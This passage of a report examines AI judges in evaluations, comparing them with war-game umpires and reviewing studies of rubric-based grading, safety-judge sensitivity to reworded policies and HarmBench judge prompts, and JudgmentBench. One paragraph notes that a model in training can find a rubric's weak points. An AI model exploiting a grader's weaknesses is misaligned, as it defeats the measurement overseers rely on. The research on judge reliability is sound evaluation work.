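The panel's pass rate was 74% and the rulebook's was 72%, so an auditor who compared only those rates would find nothing wrong, even though more than one ruling in ten had changed. Some of those changes were due to chance. Epstein estimates that random variation between repeated runs accounts for a little over half of the difference between the rulebook and a single free judge, but did not repeat the panel's rulings to measure their variation.

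The same thing could happen on an AI benchmark, where a system's average score might stay the same while many of its answers received different marks. That does little harm if people use only the average. It matters more if someone acts on the individual marks, for example by studying the failed answers.

Averages can also mislead when a ruling has two parts. On one move, the four panel members set targets of 14, 11, 17 and 12, with bonuses of 3, 3, 9 and 6. The targets look far apart, but the chances of success they implied with the bonuses were 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%, so the judges with targets of 11 and 17 gave the move the same chance. Epstein had at first taken the median target and the median bonus separately, which could produce a combination that no judge had given. That method led to a different ruling on 307 of the 378 moves.

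### Why a finding that rests on 15 rulings is fragile

Epstein checked whether the exercise's four published findings still held when the umpire changed. One finding was that the next generation of AI agents would resume its predecessors' work. This depended on 15 rulings in nine games. Under the rulebook, the agents resumed the work in six games. In the first runs of the AI umpires, the number ranged from six to nine. When Epstein repeated four of those runs, the number rose in one and fell in three.

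Another finding was that the players would adopt a condition on releasing future agents. This depended on whether a running total, to which 190 rulings contributed, crossed a threshold. The players adopted the condition in all nine games under every umpire, except in a repeat run by Gemini under the free method, where they adopted it in eight.

Some arithmetic shows why the two findings differed so much. Suppose each ruling has a 15% chance of changing on a re-run, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 15 rulings changes is then 1 − 0.85¹⁵, or about 91%, and a single change can reverse the result of a game. Nearly 30 of the 190 rulings would also change, but some would raise the running totals and others would lower them, so a result reverses only if the imbalance moves a total across the threshold.

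Epstein therefore advises evaluators to count the graded items behind each conclusion, but presents this as a hypothesis drawn from four findings. The other two findings fit it less well. The number of games in which the lab gave outside investigators access was based on 76 rulings and changed in two of the four repeat runs. The number in which the investigators named a weakness in their own evidence was based on 11 rulings and changed in one. A result's stability depends on both how many rulings support it and how close it is to its tipping point.

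### Stable rulings can still be wrong

Nobody checked any of the 378 rulings for correctness. Epstein has proposed that two human wargamers rule on 40 of the moves without seeing the AI rulings, but they have not yet done so. Until then, the lower noise of the semi-rigid method shows only that its rulings are more repeatable, because if the rulebook's odds were poor, a judge who stayed close to them would repeat the same errors.

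League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, make a similar point about AI players. Every copy of a model has the same biases, so running it a thousand times gives a precise answer that may still be inaccurate. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier. A test of how much decisions vary between runs would have given those players a perfect result on that decision.

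Epstein did not test the grading of AI work against a rubric. The war-game judge's task is similar, since it also reads a submission and decides whether it succeeds, but a war-game plan differs in many ways from a legal memo or a piece of code. Epstein calls the transfer from one task to the other "an argument and not a result" and proposes running the same methods on a real evaluation.

The evidence for the game itself is also narrow, since all nine games used one scenario and many moves recurred across games with the same wording. The second runs took place six weeks after the first, so the companies may have updated the models in between, and any resulting differences would count as re-run noise. Epstein also founded the Long Game Project, the consultancy that made the exercise, and acknowledges that it could profit if more evaluators adopted war-game methods.

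### The umpire as the dominant player

Epstein argues more broadly that evaluators should examine the judge as closely as the system under test. This draws on an argument by Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the US Naval War College, who made an early version of it in the conference paper *Adjudication* (2011). For a familiar kind of battle, umpires can use physics and the records of many small engagements to work out what might happen. No such records exist for an information war during a regional nuclear conflict. In a game about that kind of war, the umpires have to decide what could happen, what does happen and what each side learns about it. They know as little about the subject as the players do, and success in other fields tends to make them overconfident. Downes-Martin calls them the dominant players in the game and wants analysts to study their decisions as they would any other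 player's.

Downes-Martin's *Adjudication* (2013), the later article that Epstein cites, limits the complaint to games that explore unfamiliar problems and excludes those that teach officers about well-understood ones. Many AI evaluations are exploratory, because their designers want to find out what a new system can do.

Epstein argues that the judge and whoever writes the rubric together decide what the score in an AI evaluation measures. The experiment suggests that the rubric writer's influence can be large. The players put their average chance of success at 58.5%, and the rulebook's bonuses raised it to 74.3% without any judge. Whoever set those bonuses therefore moved the average by about 16 points, while the strictest and most generous AI umpires, who averaged 67% and 77%, were only 10 points apart. The rulebook may still have been right, since judges working without it also thought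 the players were too pessimistic.

Epstein proposes that every AI-judged evaluation publish an "adjudication statement" covering eight points:

1. the method, including how far the judge may depart from the rubric and whether it may abstain;
2. the judge's exact version and settings, and the software that runs it;
3. the text of the rubric and the order of the items;
4. how often judges agree, or how many rulings change when a judge from another developer grades the same items;
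5. how much of the final score depends on the judge;
6. the size and result of any human audit;
7. the number of graded items behind each conclusion;
8. the re-run noise.

Only the last of these should need an extra run. The fifth lets readers work out how far replacing the judge could move a score. If a program checks 85% of a score and an AI judge decides the other 15%, replacing the judge can move the total by at most 15 points out of 100, although that may be enough to reorder two systems with similar scores. Epstein's own statement omits exact model versions and temperature settings (which control how random a model's output is), and it includes no human audit.

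### Language models as umpires' assistants

Some war-gamers have handed free adjudication entirely to a language model. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe a system in which the model reads the players' plans and writes a story of what happens next. In its weaker rulings, the model repeated itself from turn to turn or invented plans the players had not made. Prussian umpires rolled dice to bring accidents into the game, and Hogan and Brennen got a similar effect by adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" to the prompt.

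The US Army War College kept its human umpires. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, 2025) describes a three-day exercise there in which student teams planned a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and the American response. Earlier games at the college had used strict rules and slow adjudication, with mixed results. The staff wanted the freedom of Verdy's method without its dependence on expert umpires. The article dates the trial to the academic year 2026, but a reader commented on it on 11 September 2025, so the models involved, such as ChatGPT o1, are now old.

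Each turn, the teams submitted a map and a written plan, usually five to ten pages long. The staff gave both plans to a language model and asked it to find where they clashed and recommend an outcome. The staff set no criteria, and the model used three of its own: the balance between risk and decisiveness, how well a plan combined different kinds of forces, and the plan's use of allies. These resembled the curriculum, perhaps because the staff had loaded the course material into the model first.

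When the plans led to a major battle, the human staff decided who won and the model estimated the losses. Reisswitz's umpires had looked up casualty figures in tables. In one of the model's reports, a southern landing failed, with about 70% of two brigades lost, while a northern landing gained a foothold.

The staff had to remove facts the model had made up and refine their instructions from turn to turn until its reports were usable. They also changed outcomes to suit the lesson, for example to make a team spend resources on rescuing a disabled ship. Factual questions kept coming up, such as how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours. Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield recommend that everyone agree on such figures in advance, partly to stop competitive students "from calling foul". That would bring back a few of the tables that free play had discarded, for much the same reason that Naumann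 wanted to keep them.

The staff judged the exercise a success, but they did not run the same game without the model, so it is unclear how much the model contributed.

*From Strategy to Code* (2025), which describes a trial by the NATO Joint Warfare Centre, gives some support for stricter rules. When AI ran a whole war game alone, it told a coherent story but made serious procedural errors. In a later session with people, the centre gave the AI the rules in a structured format, and the AI followed them much better and ruled more clearly than in an earlier session of the same kind. The centre published no figures. Meckel cared about realistic rulings, and following the rules better does not necessarily make rulings more realistic.

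### Where the comparison breaks down

Prussian umpires judged games mainly to teach, whereas AI judges are used mainly for measurement. *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) describes war games as a routine part of Prussian military education. A teacher can reasonably choose an unlikely result because it makes a better lesson, as the War College staff did with the disabled ship, but a grader who did so would spoil the measurement. Disagreement between umpires also did less harm in training, because two regiments could learn from their games even if their umpires would have ruled differently. Scores for two AI systems are comparable only if their judges apply the same standard.

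Two of Meckel's four complaints, that the rules were slow to use and hard to learn, apply less well to machines. A language model can read his 62 pages of rules in seconds and does not get bored, but the NATO trial shows it may still apply rules incorrectly. His other two, that rules stop an expert from using what he knows and cannot cover every situation, apply to a rubric as much as to a casualty table.

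Officers also had far less practice with the rules than an AI system can get with a rubric. A regiment might play through the winter, but a model in training may produce hundreds of thousands of graded answers, which gives it many more chances to find the rubric's weak points.

Finally, a single AI judge can grade every answer on a benchmark, so any bias it has will affect all the scores, whereas a bad umpire in one regiment did not affect games in the next. War-gamers sometimes reduce bias by rotating umpires. Rotating AI judges would require different models, since another copy of the same model would have the same bias.

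## Do written rules make an AI judge more consistent?

Written rules can make AI judges more consistent, but a list of criteria alone does little. In the best recent tests, judges agreed with one another far more when they had an official answer to check against, and they came closer to human scores when a fixed procedure turned their decisions into marks. Rules can also cause inconsistency, because some judges change their verdicts when someone rewords the rules without changing their meaning.

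A judge can be consistent in four ways. It can repeat its verdict when it grades the same work again, agree with other judge models, keep its verdict when the rubric's wording changes, and give an equivalent score on a different scale. A judge that does well on one of these may do badly on another.

### Grading the same work twice

Epstein's war-game experiment comes closest to directly testing whether rules make judges more consistent when they judge the same case again. Its judges contradicted themselves less often when they started from a rulebook's figure. Two studies of graded text also measured this kind of consistency, but neither had a judge grade the same answers repeatedly both with and without a rubric.

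In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges score each news summary from 1 to 5 three times, then compared the runs in pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a different score in 2% of pairs and GPT-6 Luna in 25%. On medical conversations, where the judges only had to decide whether an answer met a criterion, the rate of disagreement between runs ranged from 0% to 9%. Han and Kim then had a language model rewrite the most disputed clauses of each rubric. On the summaries, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite became more consistent, but Claude Opus 5.5 became less consistent, giving a different score in 11.3% of pairs, up from 8.6%.

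*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, on grading answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. When these six judges regraded an answer, they gave exactly the same mark 73% of the time. More effort made them more consistent. Luna's marks for the same answer typically varied by about 8% of full marks at low effort and 4% at high effort.

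The judges were most consistent on six questions that had no published rubric. They gave nearly every answer to those questions about the same mark, without distinguishing good answers from weaker ones, so this consistency does not count against rubrics.

### Agreement between different judges

Lin measured agreement between judges with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from the judges. A value of 1 means the choice of judge makes no difference. With the full rubric, the six judges reached 0.92. The expensive models gave nearly the same scores as much cheaper ones.

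To find out which part of the rubric mattered, Lin took 12 of the questions and removed the guidance in stages:

| What the judges received | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and score levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference, but removing the official answer as well made the judges disagree more and raised their marks by about 7% of the maximum. Without the official answer, a judge had to work out the right answer itself. Judges could do this for the mathematics question and one of the civics questions, where they still separated good answers from bad. On questions where they could only have checked answers against the official one, the gap between the marks for good and bad answers shrank to about a third of its former size.

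Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric, which explains the paper's title. The criteria and score levels, which most people would call the rubric, seem to have been redundant. That may not hold for work with no official answer, such as a legal memo. The exam essays are the closest case, and nothing helped there. The judges' scores for essays by six AI writers differed by no more than 4% of full marks, whether the judges had 26 score levels or no guidance. No human marked the essays, so they may really have been that similar.

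Clearer wording can sometimes make judges agree more. Han and Kim split each rubric into small criteria, had five judges apply them to a sample of texts, and identified the criteria the judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those criteria, using the disputed cases and the judges' reasons. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number chosen at random from the rest.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two graders. On the news summaries, alpha rose from 0.58 to 0.65 after the targeted rewriting and stayed at 0.57 after the random rewriting, so the gain came from fixing the disputed criteria rather than from rewriting in general. Neither kind of rewriting had a clear effect on medical conversations or chatbot dialogue. In the medical set, this may be because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the cases.

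### Rewording the rules

Safety judges read a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then decide whether the agent behaved safely. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote the policy in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as moving an exception from the middle of a rule to the top of the page. Three people checked that each new version kept the same meaning.

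Some verdicts change even when the same rules are re-run, so the researchers subtracted that noise. If a judge changes 4% of its verdicts on an identical re-run and 12% after a rewording, the rewording accounts for 8 percentage points. Across four small judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, rewording accounted for up to 9.1 points. For three of the four, moving an exception had the largest effect.

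The judges did respond to the policy. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as they should. But 18% to 43% of all the changes they saw came from harmless rewording of the policy in cases that human annotators had found clear. Half the cases in their main sample were ambiguous, compared with about a tenth in the benchmark they came from, so clear cases would probably make up a larger share of the changes in ordinary use.

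*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found even larger effects on HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. It kept the judge model fixed and varied the wording of the judge's prompt. Results moved by 39.6 percentage points for copyright and not at all for harassment, and several models in the middle of the ranking changed places. Without human verdicts on the disputed cases, nobody can tell which wording gave the right ranking.

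In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues argue that replacing the judge model cannot fix these errors, because they come from features of the prompt such as the order of the rubric's items and the labels of its scores. The safety study by Weng and colleagues suggests that this is too pessimistic. With a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, harmless rewording caused no more changes than a re-run did.

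### Changing the grading scale

A rubric also needs a scoring scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six AI judges score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Both groups could give fractional scores on every scale, so 3.5 out of 5 could become exactly 7 out of 10.

On a larger set of items, they checked whether each judge converted its scores in this way. On questions about toxic language and moral choices, the intraclass correlation between a judge's scores on the three scales averaged about 0.95. On open-ended chatbot answers it averaged 0.74, and only 0.48 for the small model Mistral 7B. The choice of scale therefore matters most on tasks where quality is hardest to define, which are also the tasks where evaluators most need a judge.

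The effect on agreement with people was modest:

| Scale | Intraclass correlation between average human and average AI score | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale performed best overall, but 0–10 was best for the chatbot answers and 0–100 was best for judging how similar two sentences are. Every condition included written instructions, so the study can't show whether rubrics help.

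AI judges that share a rubric can agree closely, but a different rubric can change the ranking they produce. *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, has a standard 1-to-10 rubric and a stricter one made of yes-or-no criteria. Under the standard rubric, two judges came within one point of each other on 93% of scores, but which chatbot came first depended partly on the rubric.

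### How RULERS works

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tried to remove several of these sources of variation at once. Their method, RULERS, leaves the judge model unchanged and controls everything around it, in three steps:

1. **Fix one reading of the rubric.** A language model turns the rubric into a checklist of 20 items, grouped under qualities such as organization or use of evidence. The checklist also describes where each score begins and what sort of evidence each item needs. The software saves it with a digital fingerprint, so that any later change would show, and uses the same checklist for every text.
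2. **Decide each item and quote the evidence.** The software splits the text into numbered sentences and paragraphs. The judge marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and supports its marks with exact quotations. A program checks that the quoted words really appear in the sentence the judge cited. For qualities that no short quotation can prove, such as tone, the judge can point to several passages or flag the item for a human.
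3. **Match the scores to human ones.** A formula learns from 200 texts that people have already scored how the judge's marks relate to human scores.

The software adds up the marks for each quality. Suppose organization has five items and the judge marks them 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. That makes 6 points out of 10, or 0.6. On a scale from 1 to 6, the score for organization is 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

In the third step, a regression first combines the scores for the separate qualities into the single number that best predicts the human scores in the 200 examples. The software then compares the new text's number with the numbers for those 200 texts. If it is higher than 70% of them, for example, the new text gets the score 70% of the way up the ranked list of human scores. This corrects a judge that is too harsh, too generous or gives too many scores near the middle of the scale.

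Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on school essays (ASAP 2.0), summaries (SummHF), essays by learners of English (DREsS) and sentences generated from structured data (WebNLG). They used four judge models and compared RULERS with four other methods. RULERS agreed best with human scores in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and judge model. Both exceptions were on summaries, with Llama judges.

The table shows how closely one judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human scores, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa. "Calibrated" means the researchers also applied the third step to a rival method.

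| Method | ASAP 2.0 | SummHF | DREsS | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| One overall score, calibrated | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary checklist, calibrated | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Full RULERS | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| RULERS without the fixed checklist | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| RULERS without quoted evidence | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
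| RULERS without matching to the human distribution | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Removing any part lowered agreement on all four benchmarks. Removing quoted evidence had the smallest effect, a drop of 0.02 to 0.05, and removing the matching to the human distribution generally had the largest, a drop of 0.04 to 0.11. Most of these drops are too small to be sure of. On ASAP 2.0, for example, removing the fixed checklist lowered agreement by 0.03, but the standard error of the reduced version's score was 0.045. Only the drop of 0.11 on WebNLG clearly exceeds the statistical error.

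These figures measure agreement with people, not consistency. The RULERS paper does not report how often the system changes its score on a re-run. It does report that agreement with human scores stayed relatively stable when the rubrics were paraphrased or put in reverse order. The judges it tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models, are well behind current ones.

Fixing the checklist does not remove all the variation in how a model reads a rubric, because the model may write a different checklist each time it converts the rubric. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o convert each rubric three times. It kept the main qualities each time, but the kinds of evidence it asked for varied a lot. For summaries, the number of items that needed a quotation from a single sentence averaged 11.7 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Everyone who uses the same saved checklist shares one reading of the rubric,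 but a second team starting from the same rubric might fix a different one.

### The rules or the procedure around them?

In the RULERS results, an ordinary checklist did about as well as one overall score after calibration, slightly better on three benchmarks and slightly worse on the fourth. Splitting the judgment into items was therefore not enough to produce RULERS's large gains on the two sets of essays. One possible reason is that the regression had several separate scores from RULERS but only one final score from each rival method.

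Han and Kim also tested the effect of a list on its own by presenting each original rubric as a list of small criteria before rewriting anything. Agreement among the five judges fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.56 on the news summaries and from 0.38 to 0.36 on the medical conversations. Together with Lin's finding that judges lost nothing when they had the official answer but no criteria, this is fairly good evidence that criteria by themselves do little for consistency.

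Three more specific aids did help: a correct answer to compare with, disputed wording that someone had found and rewritten, and human marks to calibrate against. Epstein's rulebook also gave the judge a number to start from, which is more specific than criteria. Several of these aids don't require a checklist. An evaluator can give a holistic judge the official answer, and calibrating a single overall score raised its agreement with people on all four RULERS benchmarks.

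### Examples and complexity

Rubric writers often add sample answers to show what each score means. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested this practice on school essays with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to compare the AI judges' rankings of the essays with those of human markers.

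For word choice in one set of essays, adding three sample essays and some background raised GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings from 0.45 to 0.55 but lowered Llama's from 0.55 to 0.51. When the task was to check whether an answer had followed instructions, samples made little difference to either judge, perhaps because the samples came from other tasks with other criteria. More samples were not always better. Cutting a long set to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people on one set of essays and raised it on another.

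Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics reduce agreement with people. GPT-4o's overall scores correlated with human scores at 0.44 under the most complex essay rubric, and at 0.70 and 0.63 under two simpler ones. Scoring each criterion separately mostly helped with the complex rubric, but mostly not with the simpler ones. However, each rubric was used for a different essay question, so the essays may account for the difference. A proper test would apply a simple and a complex rubric to the same essays.

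### Predicting the verdict from the criterion alone

If a judge compares an answer with a criterion, nobody should be able to predict its verdict reliably without seeing the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict whether the judge had marked a criterion as met from the text of the criterion alone. The criteria came from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and from a set of research questions. On standard measures that run from 0 to 1, the predictor scored above 0.5 and sometimes above 0.8, even after the researchers adjusted for one verdict being more common than the other.

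Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and their wording shows which. Most answers will advise a patient to see a doctor, but few will name the correct starting dose of a second-choice drug. A predictor could learn this difference from the wording even if the judge made no mistakes.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. For each of 493 criteria, they had a model write one answer that met the criterion and one that broke it. The judge should have given opposite verdicts, but did so for only 37.7% of the pairs. In the second test, they kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected for 16.8% of answers by one model and 32.2% of answers by another.

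These poor results are probably due more to the judge than to rubrics. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model. Another small model wrote the reversed answers and criteria, and some may not have been true opposites. For example, if a criterion rewards recommending a drug and its reversal rewards advising against it, an answer that never mentions the drug should fail both. The safety judges in the study of reworded policies were stronger models, and their verdicts moved in the right direction when the meaning of the rules changed. The predictor is still useful as a check, because an evaluator who can guess most verdicts from the rubric should find out why.

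### How a judge can be consistently wrong

Judges agree when they read a rule the same way, even if its author meant something else. Suppose a rubric asks for a "concise" summary. Some judges take this to mean short and others free of repetition, so they disagree. An editor then changes the criterion to "no longer than three sentences", and every judge gives the same verdict. If the experts cared about repetition, the judges are now more consistent but no more accurate.

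Something like this may have happened in Han and Kim's experiment. Their rewriting made the judges agree more with one another about news summaries, but no more with the experts who had rated the same summaries. Kendall's tau with the expert ratings was 0.50 before the rewriting and 0.49 after, a difference well within statistical error. On all three sets of texts, the judges' ratings were slightly closer to human ratings after the random rewriting than after the targeted rewriting, though these differences may be due to chance. The editing model's input included the judges' reasons but no human ratings, so nothing in it showed which reading the experts had in mind.

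A confusing rule can also lead separate judges to the same mistake. One HealthBench criterion tells the judge to fail an answer that asks the user follow-up questions. In a trial before the main experiment, the researchers wrote an answer made up entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer failed, but recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed it. Repeating the test would probably not expose such an error, since Haiku gave all the same verdicts when it graded the main set of medical conversations again, and a second opinion from Luna would have seemed to confirm the wrong verdict.

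Han and Kim recommend using disagreement among judges to find the unclear parts of a rubric, then using a small set of human ratings or the original raters' instructions to settle what those parts mean.

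## Which kind of judgment comes closer to expert opinion?

Which kind of judgment comes closer depends on the task and on how researchers define quality. In the most direct test, on legal work, lawyers who compared answers without a rubric came far closer to the intended order of quality than lawyers who scored answers with one, and so did AI judges. On medical questions, AI judges recognised physicians' answers best when they had a rubric specific to the question. In both tests, though, the researchers generated some or all of the answers in a way that probably favoured the method that did better.

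### Finding a yardstick

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that there is no independent way to check a teacher's judgment of complex work. Yang and colleagues discuss three substitutes for such a check, each with a weakness. Agreement among graders may arise only because they all respond to something superficial, such as length. An outside result, such as whether a legal brief won its case, can mislead because a good brief can lose when the facts favour the other side. Quality levels set in advance, as in JudgmentBench, help only if the levels really differ in quality.

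When experts' marks are the standard, the comparison depends heavily on how researchers collect those marks. If the experts filled in a rubric, a judge with the same rubric has an advantage over a judge without one, regardless of what the rubric leaves out.

### What research on human markers found

Educational researchers have studied this choice for decades. According to *A review of rubric use in higher education*, rubrics can lead different markers to read a student's work fairly similarly. Yang and colleagues, citing a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby, explain that rubrics do this by limiting what markers pay attention to. In a guide for teachers that draws on the same review, the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020) describes rubrics with separate criteria as often more accurate for identifying one student's strengths and needs, and rubrics with a single overall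 grade as easier and cheaper for large-scale testing.

Sadler thinks rubrics go wrong because they limit attention to a few criteria. One collection of criteria for written work contained more than 50, while a typical rubric has between 6 and 12, so some essays will be good or bad in ways the rubric omits. Meckel had made the same complaint about the rules of war games.

University teachers told Sadler that some work struck them as brilliant although it was not outstanding on every criterion, while other work did well on each criterion but was mediocre as a whole. Teachers commonly trusted their overall impression and adjusted the separate marks until they added up to the grade they thought right. A completed rubric may therefore record a holistic judgment that the marker had already made.

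Sadler's strict test for any list of criteria is that nobody can find outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, or mediocre work that is strong on all of them. Criteria for some technical work may pass, because correctness, efficiency and robustness may be all that quality means when a task asks for a way of solving a class of problems. Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with colleagues, so it shows that criteria and overall judgments sometimes conflict, but not how often.

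Alastair Pollitt, a British assessment researcher, proposed replacing marks with comparisons of whole pieces of work. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) explain in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that this is because adding up many small judgments tends to favour reliability at the expense of validity. In their trial, 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays, and the resulting ranking had a reliability of 0.97 out of 1.

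That figure is probably too high. The trial was adaptive, meaning software used earlier results to choose the next pair, and this inflates the usual measure of reliability. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, examined two trials on the same 150 school English essays. The adaptive trial had a reliability of 0.97 and the trial with random pairs had 0.72, but the scores from random pairs better predicted the students' other English results.

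Benton and Gallacher also tested why comparison works. Seventeen examiners had already marked all 150 essays in the ordinary way. For each comparison in the random trial, the researchers took the marks one examiner had given the two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They put these artificial comparisons through the same statistical model, and the resulting scores predicted the students' other results about as well as scores from real comparisons did. The examiners were therefore no better at comparing these essays than at marking them. Comparison beat ordinary marking here because it collected about 13 judgments of each essay instead of one and corrected for harsh markers.

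Differences like these make the two methods hard to compare fairly. In the British report *Marking reliability studies 2017* (2017), researchers could not directly compare the reliability of paired comparison and marking, because paired comparison combined all the examiners' judgments into one ranking.

### JudgmentBench: lawyers with and without a rubric

Yang and colleagues released JudgmentBench in May 2026. Its 30 tasks come from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. Sixteen concern business transactions and 14 litigation. One task is to redraft a contract clause in the client's favour, and another is to write questions for potential jurors. Legal experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts reviewed the rubrics.

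Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers. Its prompt named six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position and handling of ambiguity. The researchers set all six to the same level ("excellent", "good" or "intermediate") and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They generated 50 versions at each level for every task, so that one unusually good draft could not determine the result.

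For each task they took on, lawyers received one answer at each of the three levels. They either scored all three with the rubric or picked the better answer in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed, then switched methods for the next task. The lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. Together they gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences, so about 17 lawyers used each method on each task.

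The researchers ranked the levels by their average rubric scores, and separately by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons. They then measured the rank correlation between each ranking and the intended order. With three levels and no ties, this correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

Across the 30 tasks, agreement with expert opinion averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.49 to 1.02, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes each, compared with 4.74 minutes for a rubric score.

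Yang and colleagues then gave the same work to GPT-5.4. The table shows how well each method did, including the number of tasks on which it put two levels in the intended order:

| Grader and method | Mean rank correlation | "Good" above "intermediate" | "Excellent" above "good" | "Excellent" above "intermediate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, comparison | 0.908 | 28 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
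| Lawyers, rubric | 0.150 | 18 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4, comparison | 0.421 | 26 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4, rubric | −0.250 | 15 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

With a rubric, the lawyers did little better than chance on any pair of levels, and GPT-5.4 did worse than chance. It scored "excellent" answers above "good" ones on only 7 tasks, which suggests that something about the "excellent" answers lowered their scores. Perhaps the rubrics deduct points for every instance of a fault, such as irrelevant material, and a more ambitious answer has more places for a judge to find one. The researchers did not test this explanation.

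GPT-5.4's rankings were also closer to the lawyers' when both used comparisons. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.375 for comparisons and 0.200 for rubrics. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 0.611 and 0.242.

### Was it the rubric, the format or the answers?

JudgmentBench changed the rubric and the format together, which left two combinations untested:

| | With a rubric | Without a rubric |
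|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 0.150 | Not tested |
| Two answers side by side | Not tested | 0.908 |

The two missing results would show how much each change contributed to the gap. Other evidence on the format is mixed. In the law-exam test described earlier, an AI judge with a rubric did equally well with either format. Benton and Gallacher's explanation, that comparison collects more judgments and corrects for harsh markers, probably does not apply here. Both methods drew on about the same number of lawyers, and a harsh lawyer who scored all three answers would have lowered all three averages.

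The intended order is also open to question, because the same model wrote all three answers from the same documents. If the "intermediate" answer already contained the legal points on the rubric, a lawyer who gave it the same score as the "excellent" one was using the rubric correctly. Yang and colleagues checked for one version of this problem, in which every answer scores near the maximum, and found that the lawyers' scores were widely spread. But the scores could vary for reasons unrelated to the three levels.

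Yang and colleagues checked the levels in two ways. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience found the differences realistic. GPT-5.4 compared answers in pairs and preferred "excellent" to "good" 69 times out of 100 and "good" to "intermediate" 67 times. Because the second check was itself a holistic comparison, it could confirm only differences that such comparisons can detect. The researchers acknowledge that their prompts may have produced stylistic differences that a reader can notice without engaging with the substance.

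The results by experience raise a further doubt about whether comparison works because experienced lawyers recognise qualities they cannot list. If it did, the most experienced should have come closest to the intended order, but the correlation was 0.737 for lawyers with 4 to 7 years of experience and 0.224 for those with 20 or more. Smaller groups give noisier results, but the group with 12 to 15 years was slightly smaller than the most senior one and still reached 0.549. The senior lawyers may have been worse judges, or they may have valued something other than what the prompt had varied. The correlation for their rubric scores was even lower, at −0.070, so comparison had the advantage in this group too.

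The prompts also moved all six qualities up or down together. Real work is often uneven, for instance thorough but unclear. Yang and colleagues think rubrics might do better on such work, because separate marks can record a trade-off that a single preference cannot show.

Better rubrics might also narrow the gap. Han and Kim mention a later method, CalibratedRubric, that removes criteria on which AI judges disagree with one another. Removing them raised agreement with the human labels in JudgmentBench, which suggests that some of the original criteria were adding noise.

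### How specific a rubric needs to be

A study of medical answers kept the format constant. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, had AI judges score one answer at a time with four kinds of guidance. They used questions from HealthBench:

| Guidance | What the judge received |
|---|---|
| None | A request for one overall score |
| General | Five qualities, such as accuracy and completeness |
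| Shared | Criteria from a pool of 37 that apply to many questions |
| Question-specific | Physicians' criteria for that particular question |

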